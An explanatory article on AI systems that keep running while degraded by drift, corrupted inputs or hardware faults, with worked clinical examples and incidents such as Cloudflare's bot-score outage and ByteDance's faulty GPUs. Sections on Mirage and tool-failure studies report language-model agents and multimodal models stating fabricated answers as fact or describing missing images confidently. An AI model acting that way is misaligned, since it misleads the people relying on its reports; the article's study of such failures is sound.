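# Running AI systems while they are degraded by drift, corrupted data or partial faults

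## What does it mean for an AI system to keep running while degraded?

An AI system can keep producing output after it has stopped working as intended. Conditions may no longer match the data it was trained on, its inputs may have become corrupted, or one of its parts may have failed while the rest keep running. Any of these can happen without an attacker and go unnoticed for months.

Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, uses a model to score every request for signs that it came from a bot rather than a person. The model depends on a file, refreshed every few minutes, that lists the features of a request it uses. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate rows (Cloudflare, 2025). Machines on the newer version of Cloudflare's routing software crashed, and visitors saw error pages. Machines on the older version showed no error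 but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots based on that score would have turned away many human visitors.

The older machines were in degraded operation, which is the continued use of a system that still produces output but has fallen below its intended performance. Intended performance is the level, under stated conditions, at which the operator approved the system for use. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, and may be neither its developer nor the person using it.

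The words "under stated conditions" affect whether a system counts as degraded. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model called VSAIL that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked how many flagged patients clinicians would have to screen to find one true case. The monthly median was 19 in the first year. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the median jumped to 136. Among the original group it stayed close to its old level, at 22. The model itself had hardly changed, so whether it was degraded depends on which patients the approval covered.

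### Crashed, weak from the start, or cheap on purpose

A degraded machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its accuracy, fairness or safety gets worse, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources. The usual checks on a software service (uptime, speed and error rate) can all look healthy in the meantime. The people who depend on the system get no notice of the problem, whereas after a crash they would see an error or no response and know they had to do without it.

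Other systems never worked well. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built and deployed a tool that combines three existing detectors to judge whether an image is AI-generated. One detector scored 0.62 on a set of face photographs and 0.48 on a small set of screenshots, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had not deteriorated. Its documentation described it as a proof of concept for older image generators and directed users to a newer detector. Such a detector has no better earlier state to restore, so it should be replaced rather than repaired.

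An operator may also deliberately run a smaller model, or allow less computation per answer, to save money. Users may get worse answers, but if the operator tested and approved that level of performance, it is the intended level for the cheaper service. A reduced mode, by contrast, is operation with fewer functions, narrower conditions or lower speed, which the operator or the system selects because of an impairment. Users may find all of these hard to tell apart, which is one reason to ask what the operator approved as well as how good the output looks.

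### Three causes

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the true outcome. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* gives the example of a fraud-detection model trained before the pandemic, which might perform badly after shopping patterns changed. This can happen even when every part of the system is working correctly. There are several types of drift, and they affect accuracy differently.

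Data corruption means that inputs or stored values no longer represent what they are supposed to represent. In a consent order against the credit bureau Equifax, the CFPB (2025), the US consumer-finance regulator, found that a coding error introduced in 2022 had led the company to give lenders wrong credit scores and attributes. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors*, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them had scores at least 25 points too low. A score with an error of that size is still a plausible credit score. Data can also be corrupted earlier, during a model's training. According to AdExchanger's *Unity's AI ad platform is out of beta after a complete rebuild*, the games-software company Unity took in inaccurate data from a large customer in 2022, which corrupted its advertising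 tool's training data and hurt the tool's performance.

A partial fault is the failure of one component (a sensor, a chip, a pool of servers, a software tool) while the rest of the system runs. In the image checker that Singh and colleagues built, one of the three detectors failed on certain Apple computers. A defect in the software that prepares calculations for the graphics processor made it return "not a number" for every image. That detector supplied three of the five scores behind each verdict. The final model calculated a probability from the other two scores but presented it as based on all five. The checker rated the same document as certainly AI-generated on one run and almost certainly genuine on another.

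### From fault to failure

The field of dependable computing has terms for how problems spread through a system, and they fit degraded AI systems well. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's internal state that has gone wrong and may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service that reaches the user departs from correct service.

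The Cloudflare incident had a fault, an error and a failure. The fault was a database query that did not specify which database to read. While the query had access to only one, the fault was harmless, or dormant, as Avižienis and colleagues would call it. The permissions change activated it by making a second database visible. The error was the resulting file, which had more than 200 features when the model normally used about 60. In the 2004 vocabulary, the failure was signalled on the newer machines, which returned error pages, and unsignalled on the older ones, which gave zero scores.

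A silent fault is a fault that raises no error signal, so that wrong output looks like ordinary output. (Anyone who goes back to the 2004 paper should beware of its term "silent failure", which means a system that delivers nothing at all.)

Drift does not quite fit this scheme, because no component breaks. But the paper allows for faults in the specification, including omissions in its description of the system's operating environment. On that reading, the fault in a drifting fraud model is the assumption, made by whoever approved it, that future customers would shop like past ones.

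The chain also runs from one system to the next, because a component's failure is a fault for whatever relies on it. *SilentProbe* (2026) gives an example with agents, which are language models that call outside software tools to complete a task. Of the 192 complete runs it reports, 94 ended with a tool returning zero rows of data. In 11 of those 94, the model tried again with synonyms for its search term, but it never tried the term the tool would accept and recovered no data. An agent does nothing wrong by cautiously reporting an empty result, but one model asserted in nine of ten such runs that the thing it had looked for did not exist.

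### Why learned models make faults quiet

A conventional program often stops with an error when something is missing, such as a file it needs. A learned model is a long calculation on numbers, and almost any set of numbers of the right shape will produce a normal-looking answer. Somebody has to build a separate check to detect nonsensical inputs.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested this with models that read both text and images. They asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about pictures in 20 categories, but left out the pictures. In more than 60% of cases on average, the models confidently described visual details without mentioning that the picture was missing. When prompts included the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases. A failed upload, which ought to be one of the most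 obvious faults, can therefore lead a model to diagnose melanoma. Those models now have successors, but Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, still found rates between 57.3% and 75.0% across 14 models in June 2026.

The code around the model can also hide failures. In an early version of the image checker, each detector returned 0.0 when it could not read a file. Because 0 meant "real" and 1 meant "AI-generated", an unreadable file counted as a confident finding that the image was real. Singh and colleagues listed eleven defects that had corrupted results without raising an error, and in nine of them the software had recorded a failure as an ordinary value. They note that this is one team's experience with one system, so it doesn't show how common such defects are.

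A third reason is that a model with many inputs can rely on the others when one goes bad. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich warns that when a data table stops updating, a learning system adjusts and its behaviour stays reasonably good while slowly decaying. Google's app store, Play, once used a table that was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the rate of app installs by 2%. This redundancy protects users, but it also removes the sudden drop in performance that would have prompted an engineer to investigate.

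Developers can make a model's failures easier to notice, but doing so has drawbacks. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse stopped it from answering questions about blank images. The model still answered some questions about a genuine image of the wrong subject, and it began to refuse some valid images.

### Labels and calibration

An operator needs labels to know for certain that performance has fallen. A label is the true outcome used to score a prediction, such as whether the patient came back to hospital or whether the payment was fraudulent. Labels often arrive late, and some predictions never get one. The label for a prediction about the next 30 days can take up to 30 days to arrive.

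Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of readmission, about 20 of them should be readmitted. A simple check divides the number of observed outcomes by the number the model predicted, so 1 means agreement on average. But a model can score 1 and still be wrong about particular groups. If it predicts 10 readmissions in a low-risk group and 40 in a high-risk group, and the actual numbers are 20 and 30, both totals are 50 and the ratio is 1. The model still predicted too few readmissions in the low-risk group and too many in the high-risk group.

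Even a real change in the ratio can have more than one explanation. Davis and colleagues followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt from 2018 to early 2022 and saw a possible downward trend in the last year, with fewer patients returning than the model predicted. The model could have been losing its calibration, but the hospital could equally have been getting better at keeping patients well.

### What the operator can do

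Once an operator knows or suspects that a system has declined, it has six options.

1. Continue as before. This can be a reasoned decision about a small loss. It is also what happens by default when nobody has noticed, as with the stale table at Google Play.

2. Continue with a warning. The output stays the same and the user learns that it is less reliable. The image checker did this by naming the detectors that had given no score. Yet with four of the five scores missing and the last one pointing to "real", it put the probability that the image was AI-generated at 0.9985. Singh and colleagues describe this as "a confident answer with a warning label", and the label did not make the answer any less wrong-headed.

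3. Restrict. The operator keeps the system for the cases it still handles well and withdraws it from the others. For the image checker, Singh and colleagues propose giving no verdict unless two detectors of different design have both reported. At Vanderbilt, restriction would have meant going back to the original group of patients.

4. Switch to a fallback, which is whatever does the work when the system does not: a simpler model, a rule, a person or nothing. During its outage Cloudflare moved two services onto an older version of its routing software. The older version had the same problem, but the damage there was smaller.

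5. Repair while running. Naveed and colleagues list fixing the data, changing the configuration, returning to an earlier model and retraining. Cloudflare's repair was to distribute an earlier, good copy of the feature file, and most of its services recovered about three hours after the first errors.

6. Stop. Davis and colleagues note that drift has already forced the deactivation of some commercial clinical tools. A hospital may have little choice here, because the licence for a proprietary model may forbid the hospital to recalibrate or retrain it.

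Whether to keep a degraded system running depends on how bad the decline is, how certain the operator is of it, and what would replace the system. The replacement is easy to neglect because a fallback sounds safe. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a triage tool for patients who speak Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. When no model was available, an early build fell back on matching keywords. It missed most of the critical cases and labelled these patients as able to wait their ordinary turn, with no indication of uncertainty. The developers did not keep the script behind their measurements, so only the direction of this result is reliable, not its size. Because staff do not triage patients whom the system has already triaged, the keyword rule was worse than having no tool. The developers replaced it with an error message that tells staff to assess the patient themselves.

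Operators also can't be sure of detecting a decline. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring method or tool, but only nine of those tested it in live use.

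## How does a model get worse when the world changes?

Drift can affect the cases a model receives or how those cases turn out. Statisticians describe both with the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting inputs x together with label y. There are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(x) is how common each kind of input is, and P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, which a risk model estimates. P(y) is how common each outcome is overall, which in medicine is the prevalence. P(x|y) describes what cases with a given outcome look like. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* uses the term dataset shift for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes between training and use.

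The right repair depends on which part of the distribution has changed. Recalibration adjusts the probabilities a model puts out without changing its weights. Retraining fits the model again on newer data. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual recalibration methods keep cases in the same order of risk. These methods therefore can't fix a model that has started to put cases in the wrong order.

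### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed. For example, a hospital might admit more older patients while the risk at any given age stays the same. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of patients under 60 and 15% of older ones. If the older group grows from 20% to 40% of patients, the overall error rate rises from 7% to 9%, although no individual prediction has got worse. Recalibration does little here, because applying one adjustment to all the scores would also spoil good predictions. Retraining helps if the model had seen too few older patients, but not if their outcomes are harder to predict.

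In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays fixed. For example, a disease becomes rarer, but the people who have it look the same as before. The model still separates the sick from the healthy as well as before, but its probabilities are now too high. Recalibration can correct them exactly if the operator knows the new prevalence, whereas retraining would mostly relearn the same distinction between sick and healthy patients. To recalibrate, the operator multiplies the odds the model gives each patient by the new odds of having the disease divided by the old odds. If prevalence falls from 2% to 0.5%, the multiplier is about 0.246, and a predicted risk of 20% becomes 5.8%.

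In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same inputs now lead to a different outcome. P(x) may stay fixed, in which case the inputs look normal. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine. After vaccination became widespread, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk of death. Recalibration would be enough if vaccination had lowered everyone's odds of death by the same factor, but only some patients were vaccinated, so their ranking by risk changed too. The model would need retraining, probably with vaccination status as a new input.

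Real changes often combine these types, and researchers don't use the terms consistently. Some medical papers use "concept drift" for any loss of performance, whatever caused it.

### An alert system when the condition becomes rarer

Label shift can make a model much worse without changing the figures that developers usually quote for it. For example, an alert system might have 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of the people who have a condition) and 95% specificity (it raises no alert for 95% of the people who don't). Both figures depend only on P(x|y), which label shift doesn't change, so they stay the same when the condition becomes rarer.

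| Per 100,000 people | Prevalence 2% | Prevalence 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 1,600 | 400 |
| False alerts | 4,900 | 4,975 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 24.6% | 7.4% |

Staff used to find one true case in every four alerts, and now they find one in every thirteen. The number of alerts has fallen by only about a sixth, so staff do nearly as much checking to find about a quarter as many cases. To bring the share of alerts that are true cases back to 24.6% without missing more cases, the system would have to raise false alerts for about 1.2% of healthy people rather than 5%. Recalibration can't achieve that. The operator can raise the alert threshold, but the system will then miss more people who have the condition.

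The same arithmetic can make a new product look better than it is. Developers often test on data with an unusually large share of positive cases. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that the share of alerts that are correct in such a test may not hold in routine practice.

Kolla and colleagues found a milder version in a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify patients likely to enter hospital or die within 90 days. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of patients with one of these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and the share of flags that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Applying the 2016 sensitivity and false-alert rate to the lower prevalence gives about 14.9%, so the lower prevalence accounts for most of the fall. The outcomes may have been rarer partly because patients stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic, so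 this isn't necessarily pure label shift. The usual threshold flags the top tenth of patients by rank, so recalibrating the probabilities wouldn't change who is flagged.

The score's ability to rank patients held steady, so an operator watching only that measure would have seen no problem. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking and calibration diverged more. The researchers built a model on records from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients at a hospital in Western Australia would need admission, then replayed 2018 to 2023 without updating it. The probability that the model ranked an admitted patient above one who went home averaged 0.875, slightly better than the initial 0.860. But the average gap between predicted and observed admission rates rose from 0.012 to 0.047,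 and the daily forecast of beds went from almost exact to wrong by 7.4 beds. The starting figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the same two years as the data used to build the model. Even so, a hospital using the forecast to decide how many beds to prepare would have noticed the decline.

Retraining every six months cut the error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better. Williams and colleagues retrained on all the earlier records each time, and they note that this may have given recent changes too little weight.

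### Sudden, gradual, seasonal and recurring change

The pandemic is the standard example of sudden change. In Western Australia, the admission model had its worst quarter in early 2022, during the state's first major wave. The veterans' score showed no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic disrupted care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a calculator that estimates the risk of nausea after surgery. The fixed version set off a monitoring alarm during the pandemic, but a version that the researchers kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

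Gradual change is harder to notice because no single month looks alarming. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* found strong evidence of decline in all the models it compared, along with seasonal fluctuations. Such fluctuations can mislead an operator who checks too rarely. Kolla and colleagues used one score per patient each December, and they acknowledge that this could not show changes within the year.

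A model's errors can follow a yearly cycle even when the data show no visible yearly pattern. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found this in models that predicted flight delays and patients' waiting times. When they cut a weather model's training data from a full year to three months, the cycle in its errors became stronger and its peaks higher.

In recurring change, earlier conditions return on no fixed schedule, as when an epidemic comes back after a quiet period. Retraining only on recent data can leave a model less prepared for their return, because the last episode is no longer in its training set. Keeping all the data can also hurt, because old records may describe conditions that no longer hold, and there is no general rule for how far back the data should go.

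How long a change lasts also affects the choice of repair. Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, such as the move to remote appointments.

### Do most models decline with age?

According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, every prediction model eventually becomes outdated, usually without a stated expiry date. Predicting when this will happen is much harder than knowing that it will.

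Vela and colleagues tried to measure ageing directly. They took 32 datasets: delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and two weather series from Basel. They fitted four standard types of model to each, making 128 pairs of model and dataset. They simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time, and divided the later error by the error at the start. They observed decline in 91% of the pairs.

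The 91% is the share of tested pairs that declined, not an estimate of how many deployed models fail. Airports and shares supply 26 of the 32 datasets, which are not a random sample of systems in use. Four models share each dataset, so the 128 pairs are not independent. The researchers kept only pairs that predicted well at the start, which leaves more room to fall than to improve. They never updated a model once it was in use, though many operators would. The paper also gives no numerical cut-off for decline, so the 91% may include losses too small to matter to an operator. However, the researchers probably lowered the figure by excluding datasets with abrupt changes, which would have hurt the models more.

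The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the model and on P(x, y), so a lasting decline means that the distribution has moved, even if a graph of the target looks smooth. Vela and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift because models declined even on data that looked stable. Their more useful result is that the same change can badly degrade one model and leave another accurate. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate.

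Later studies found that the loss of accuracy also depends on the choice of model. Holzinger and Colletti trained image models to tell male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013. Convolutional networks, which pick up local detail well, reached about 93% accuracy on portraits from the training period and lost nearly 14 percentage points on later ones. A simpler network started at about 69% and lost only 7 points. The convolutional networks were still more accurate on later portraits on average, by about 79% to 62%, but their lead disappeared when the gap in years became very large. Most models lost only about 3 points over the years when the task was to sort scientific abstracts by subject.

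*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among clinical models. After eight years, performance had fallen by 24.8% with one training method and by 1.8% with another, but the more stable method initially had the lowest worst-case performance.

There is also evidence that some models stay stable for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained models on single years of data from public hospitals in Hong Kong, from 2008 to 2017, and tested them on data from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.85 at ranking patients by risk of death, against 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data. These scores measure ranking, however, and in Western Australia ranking held up while calibration failed. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical forecasting models, cites one study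 in which calibration was stable for about three years. It also says that calibration often appeared to worsen within one to three years, and that few studies followed a model for more than 12 months. Nobody has a reliable figure for how long a typical deployed model lasts.

### When the model changes the outcome

A warning about a patient is meant to change what happens to the patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient's blood pressure is going to fall dangerously low within six hours. If staff respond with fluids and steroids and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm.

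Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of deteriorating, and 60 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, and only 30 deteriorate. The ratio of observed to predicted cases is 0.5, so the model appears to predict twice the true risk. If the operator recalibrates it to match, the next 100 such patients will get a predicted risk of 30%. If staff treat only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, they will no longer treat this group, and 60 will deteriorate instead of 30.

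This is a kind of concept shift, because treatment has changed P(y|x), but the model's own use caused it. Researchers call the general effect performative prediction. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains that retraining doesn't avoid the problem, because a model fitted to the new records also learns the effect of the old model. Scotland's health service faced this when preparing a new version of its score for emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could see the previous version's scores and might act on them.

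Feedback can also make a bad prediction look right. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model, its estimate for such patients drops to zero, even if better technology could by then have saved some of them.

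So measured accuracy can be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while its use harms patients, and that a drop in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping them.

One solution is to record the treatments and estimate what would have happened without them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) says that this is often impractical, particularly in UK healthcare, where many settings lack the necessary digital systems. Its alternative is a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care goes ahead without the model's score. The score can't affect their outcomes, so those outcomes can be used to update the model. But if the model works, these patients miss its benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues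 suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or units to use the model or not, which would show whether it improves outcomes, but such trials can take years. An easier first step is to measure how often staff follow the warnings. If they nearly always do, apparent false alarms may be cases where treatment prevented the predicted outcome.

### Why many shifts do no harm

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, distinguish shifts that lower a model's performance from shifts that don't, and argue that only the harmful ones should raise an alarm. A test that looks only at inputs can show that patients or customers have changed without showing that predictions have got worse.

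A shift can be harmless for several reasons. The input that changed may have little weight in the model. The new cases may be as easy to predict as the old ones, or easier. In the example with error rates of 5% and 15%, an influx of younger patients would lower the average error rate. A prediction can also change without affecting any decision. If doctors act when the predicted risk reaches 20%, a change from 3% to 4% doesn't affect what they do.

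A large change in an important input does not necessarily harm every use of a model. At the Australian hospital, the mix of reasons for coming to the emergency department, one of the model's most influential inputs, differed greatly from the training data in all but one quarter. The model's ranking of patients still held up on average over the six years. The shift might not have mattered to someone deciding which patient to see first, but the bed manager had a real problem.

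Davis and colleagues suggest that when a model's inputs change, it may not need updating until the change affects its accuracy enough to matter clinically. They also note that retraining can fit a model too closely to a small recent sample, and that it may do no better than recalibration.

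## What do corrupted inputs and faulty components do to a model?

Drift can spoil a model's predictions even when every part of the system works. With corrupted data or partial faults, the patients or customers may still be the kind the model was built for, but the system gives the model wrong data about them or miscalculates. The fault can start in a sensor, the data pipeline (the software that collects and prepares the inputs), a tool that a language model calls, the software that serves the model to its users, or the chip that does the arithmetic.

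### Wrong values from the data pipeline

Suppose a hospital model estimates the risk that a patient will deteriorate. It uses age and blood lactate, a substance that builds up when the body's tissues are short of oxygen. The model calculates a score z and turns it into a probability p:

z = −5 + 0.02 × age + 0.8 × lactate

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 millimoles per litre has a z of −0.4, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 40%. The table shows how the prediction for the same patient changes when the pipeline delivers a different value.

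| What the pipeline does | Lactate the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the right value | 4.0 | 40% |
| Fills a missing result with zero | 0 | 2.7% |
| Fills a missing result with a typical value | 1.0 | 5.7% |
| Repeats yesterday's result | 1.5 | 8.3% |
| Switches to milligrams per decilitre | 36 | over 99.9% |

Every figure in the last column is a valid probability, so the software reports no error. If staff respond to risks above 20%, three of the four faults leave a very ill patient without an alert. A check for implausible readings would catch the 0 and the 36 but not the 1.0 and the 1.5, which are normal results for a healthy person.

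Filling in missing inputs with a default value can work for years and then become dangerous when inputs start to go missing for a different reason. Doctors mostly order a lactate test when they are worried, so patients without a result are usually in better condition, and a typical value is a reasonable guess for them. If the link to the laboratory breaks, the sickest patients get the typical value too. Adding an input that marks a result as missing may not help, because the model will have learned from its training data that a missing result is a good sign. The pipeline has to distinguish a test that nobody ordered from one whose result never arrived.

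Averages can hide a fault that affects only a small share of patients. Suppose a model's predicted risk averages 10% across a hospital, and a fault cuts the prediction to 2% for one patient in twenty. The overall average falls only to 9.6%.

Pipelines can also lose whole records. Meta describes how a single computation error led to missing rows in an application that used Spark, a program for processing large datasets. A table with missing rows looks like any other table, so someone has to compare the row counts before and after processing to detect the loss.

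### Noisy, blinded and missing sensors

A camera can degrade gradually. Random noise changes individual pixels, and blur removes fine edges. Glare raises part of the image to maximum brightness, and no later processing can recover the lost detail.

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C, a standard test of how image classifiers handle corrupted images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to a well-known set of photographs. They found that newer classifiers made fewer mistakes on clean photographs but lost about as much accuracy to corruption as older ones. The test applies one simulated corruption at a time, but real images can have several at once, as when a camera has a dirty lens on a wet night.

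Extra sensors help only if the system can identify which one has failed. Suppose three sensors put an obstacle at 39, 40 and 41 metres, and the system uses the average, 40. The third sensor then fails and reports its maximum range of 200 metres. The average jumps to 93, but the middle value is still 40. With only two sensors, reading 40 and 200, the system could detect a fault but not which reading was wrong.

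A neural network that combines several sensors has no explicit rule for handling a failed one. Unless its training data included cases with a sensor missing, it may treat a black camera image as a picture of something dark. Developers can blank out sensors at random during training so that the network learns to use the others. But the others can't always replace the missing sensor. When a car's cameras fail, radar can still measure the distance to the vehicle ahead but can't detect the color of a traffic light, so the driver may have to take over.

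### Tools that return half the data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested what language-model agents do when tools such as databases and web services fail. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files and databases. In each of 2,100 runs, they made a tool fail in one of nine ways. The agents still reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% of runs, they stated a wrong answer as fact. In the rest, they gave no result or reported that the data were unavailable.

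Partial data did the most harm. In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Agents gave false answers in 38% of runs with this type of fault, but in only 15% of runs where the system refused them permission to read a file. The 38% is probably too low, because in about 100 of the 324 runs the fault never took effect.

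To check whether the returned data affected the rate of false answers, the researchers kept the failing call the same and changed only what it returned. A misleading partial result led to false answers in 35% of runs, an empty result in 20% and an explicit refusal in 16%. The weakest model gave false answers almost as often after a refusal (33%) as after a partial result (37%).

Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It didn't help with partial data, where the rate rose from 38% to 40%, probably because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed.

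It worked better to have a second, stronger model supervise the agent after errors, with help from ordinary code that compared the final answer with the tools' output. False answers fell to 10.8% overall, but only to 32% for partial data. If the agent receives only half the rows and adds them correctly, its answer matches the tools' output, so the check finds nothing wrong. To catch the error, the agent or its supervisor would need a fact from elsewhere, such as how many rows the table should have.

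Kaynar and colleagues caused all these faults themselves, so their results show what happens after a tool fails but not how often tools fail in practice. Better models may reduce the problem without removing it. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four models, gave false answers in 5.5% of all runs but in 27% of runs with partial data.

### Why memory protection misses bad arithmetic

Silent data corruption is when hardware changes a value, or calculates it wrongly, without signalling an error. Meta puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, though it doesn't give a time period, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. At Meta's rate, a training run on 16,000 chips would include about 16 faulty ones.

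Data-centre chips usually protect their memory with error-correcting code, or ECC. When the chip stores a number, it also stores extra check bits calculated from that number. If a stored bit flips, the number and its check bits no longer match. The most common version of ECC can correct one wrong bit and detect two.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory doesn't detect calculation errors. If the arithmetic unit adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with the correct check bits for 5, so the chip finds no mismatch when it reads them back. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that ECC can also miss three or more flipped bits in memory, and errors on unprotected connections between components.

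### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, do most of the calculation in large language models. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs with confirmed silent faults from training clusters at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Ten had failed offline tests based on real training work, and the other 13 were found when they disrupted live training.

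Only a quarter of the confirmed cases appeared in tests before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months, a tenth within six months, and about 40% around a year after deployment. These are percentages of a few dozen GPUs at most, so the timing is approximate. But passing tests on delivery clearly doesn't guarantee that a GPU will keep working correctly. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once errors began, they usually became more frequent.

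Zheng and colleagues compared three standard tests, which run diagnostic software or long artificial calculations, and found that they caught 20%, 30% and 37.5% of the defective GPUs. Many of the faults appeared only with particular operations and numbers. The researchers tested four of the GPUs on matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a language model, using six number formats. All four made errors in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic but none in either 16-bit format, so a test that used only 16-bit numbers would not have detected the faults.

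The hardware's own monitoring didn't help identify the faults either. Temperature, clock speed and device status looked the same as on healthy GPUs, and the number of ECC errors was unrelated to the faults.

When symptoms did appear, they misled engineers. In one case, a GPU corrupted a count of how much data to send to each part of a model, and the program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct. In another, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. The loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, jumped in the first two runs but stayed normal in the next two, which made the engineers suspect silent data corruption. The loss then jumped in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps from before. This strengthened their suspicion, because a software bug would usually cause trouble at the same point each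 time. In other cases, engineers have spent days or weeks looking for a bug that didn't exist.

### Finding the faulty GPU by replay

Repeating a GPU's work on another GPU and comparing the results can reveal a fault, but healthy GPUs can also produce different results, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001.

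ByteDance fixes the order of operations throughout training so that healthy GPUs produce bit-for-bit identical results. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

In a large training run, groups of GPUs hold copies of the same model and work on different data. When something looks wrong, ByteDance's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, goes back to a checkpoint and divides the groups into halves. It gives both halves the same data and compares short digital fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If the fingerprints differ and it is unclear which half is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare healthy machines.

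The operator then removes the suspect group and resumes training on the remaining machines from the last verified checkpoint. The replay takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job can restart within an hour. While training continues, SDCHunter compares the suspect group with a healthy one, layer by layer, until it reaches the first number that differs. This identifies the faulty GPU in less than another hour.

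SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. They report that it detected all the confirmed defective GPUs in their real-world comparison. This doesn't show how many faults it misses, because SDCHunter starts only after somebody notices a symptom, and a defective GPU that never causes one would not be among those confirmed. SDCHunter caught 91% of the faults that the researchers planted.

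### How one error gets into the saved weights

In each training step, a model first makes predictions (the forward pass). It then works out how to change each weight to reduce the loss (the backward pass). The result for each weight is called its gradient. In the simplest version of training:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a faulty GPU adds an error e to the gradient, the new weight is wrong by the learning rate times e. The next step starts from that wrong weight, and nothing in the update formula restores the correct value. Later steps may bring the loss back down, but every later checkpoint contains the effects of the error.

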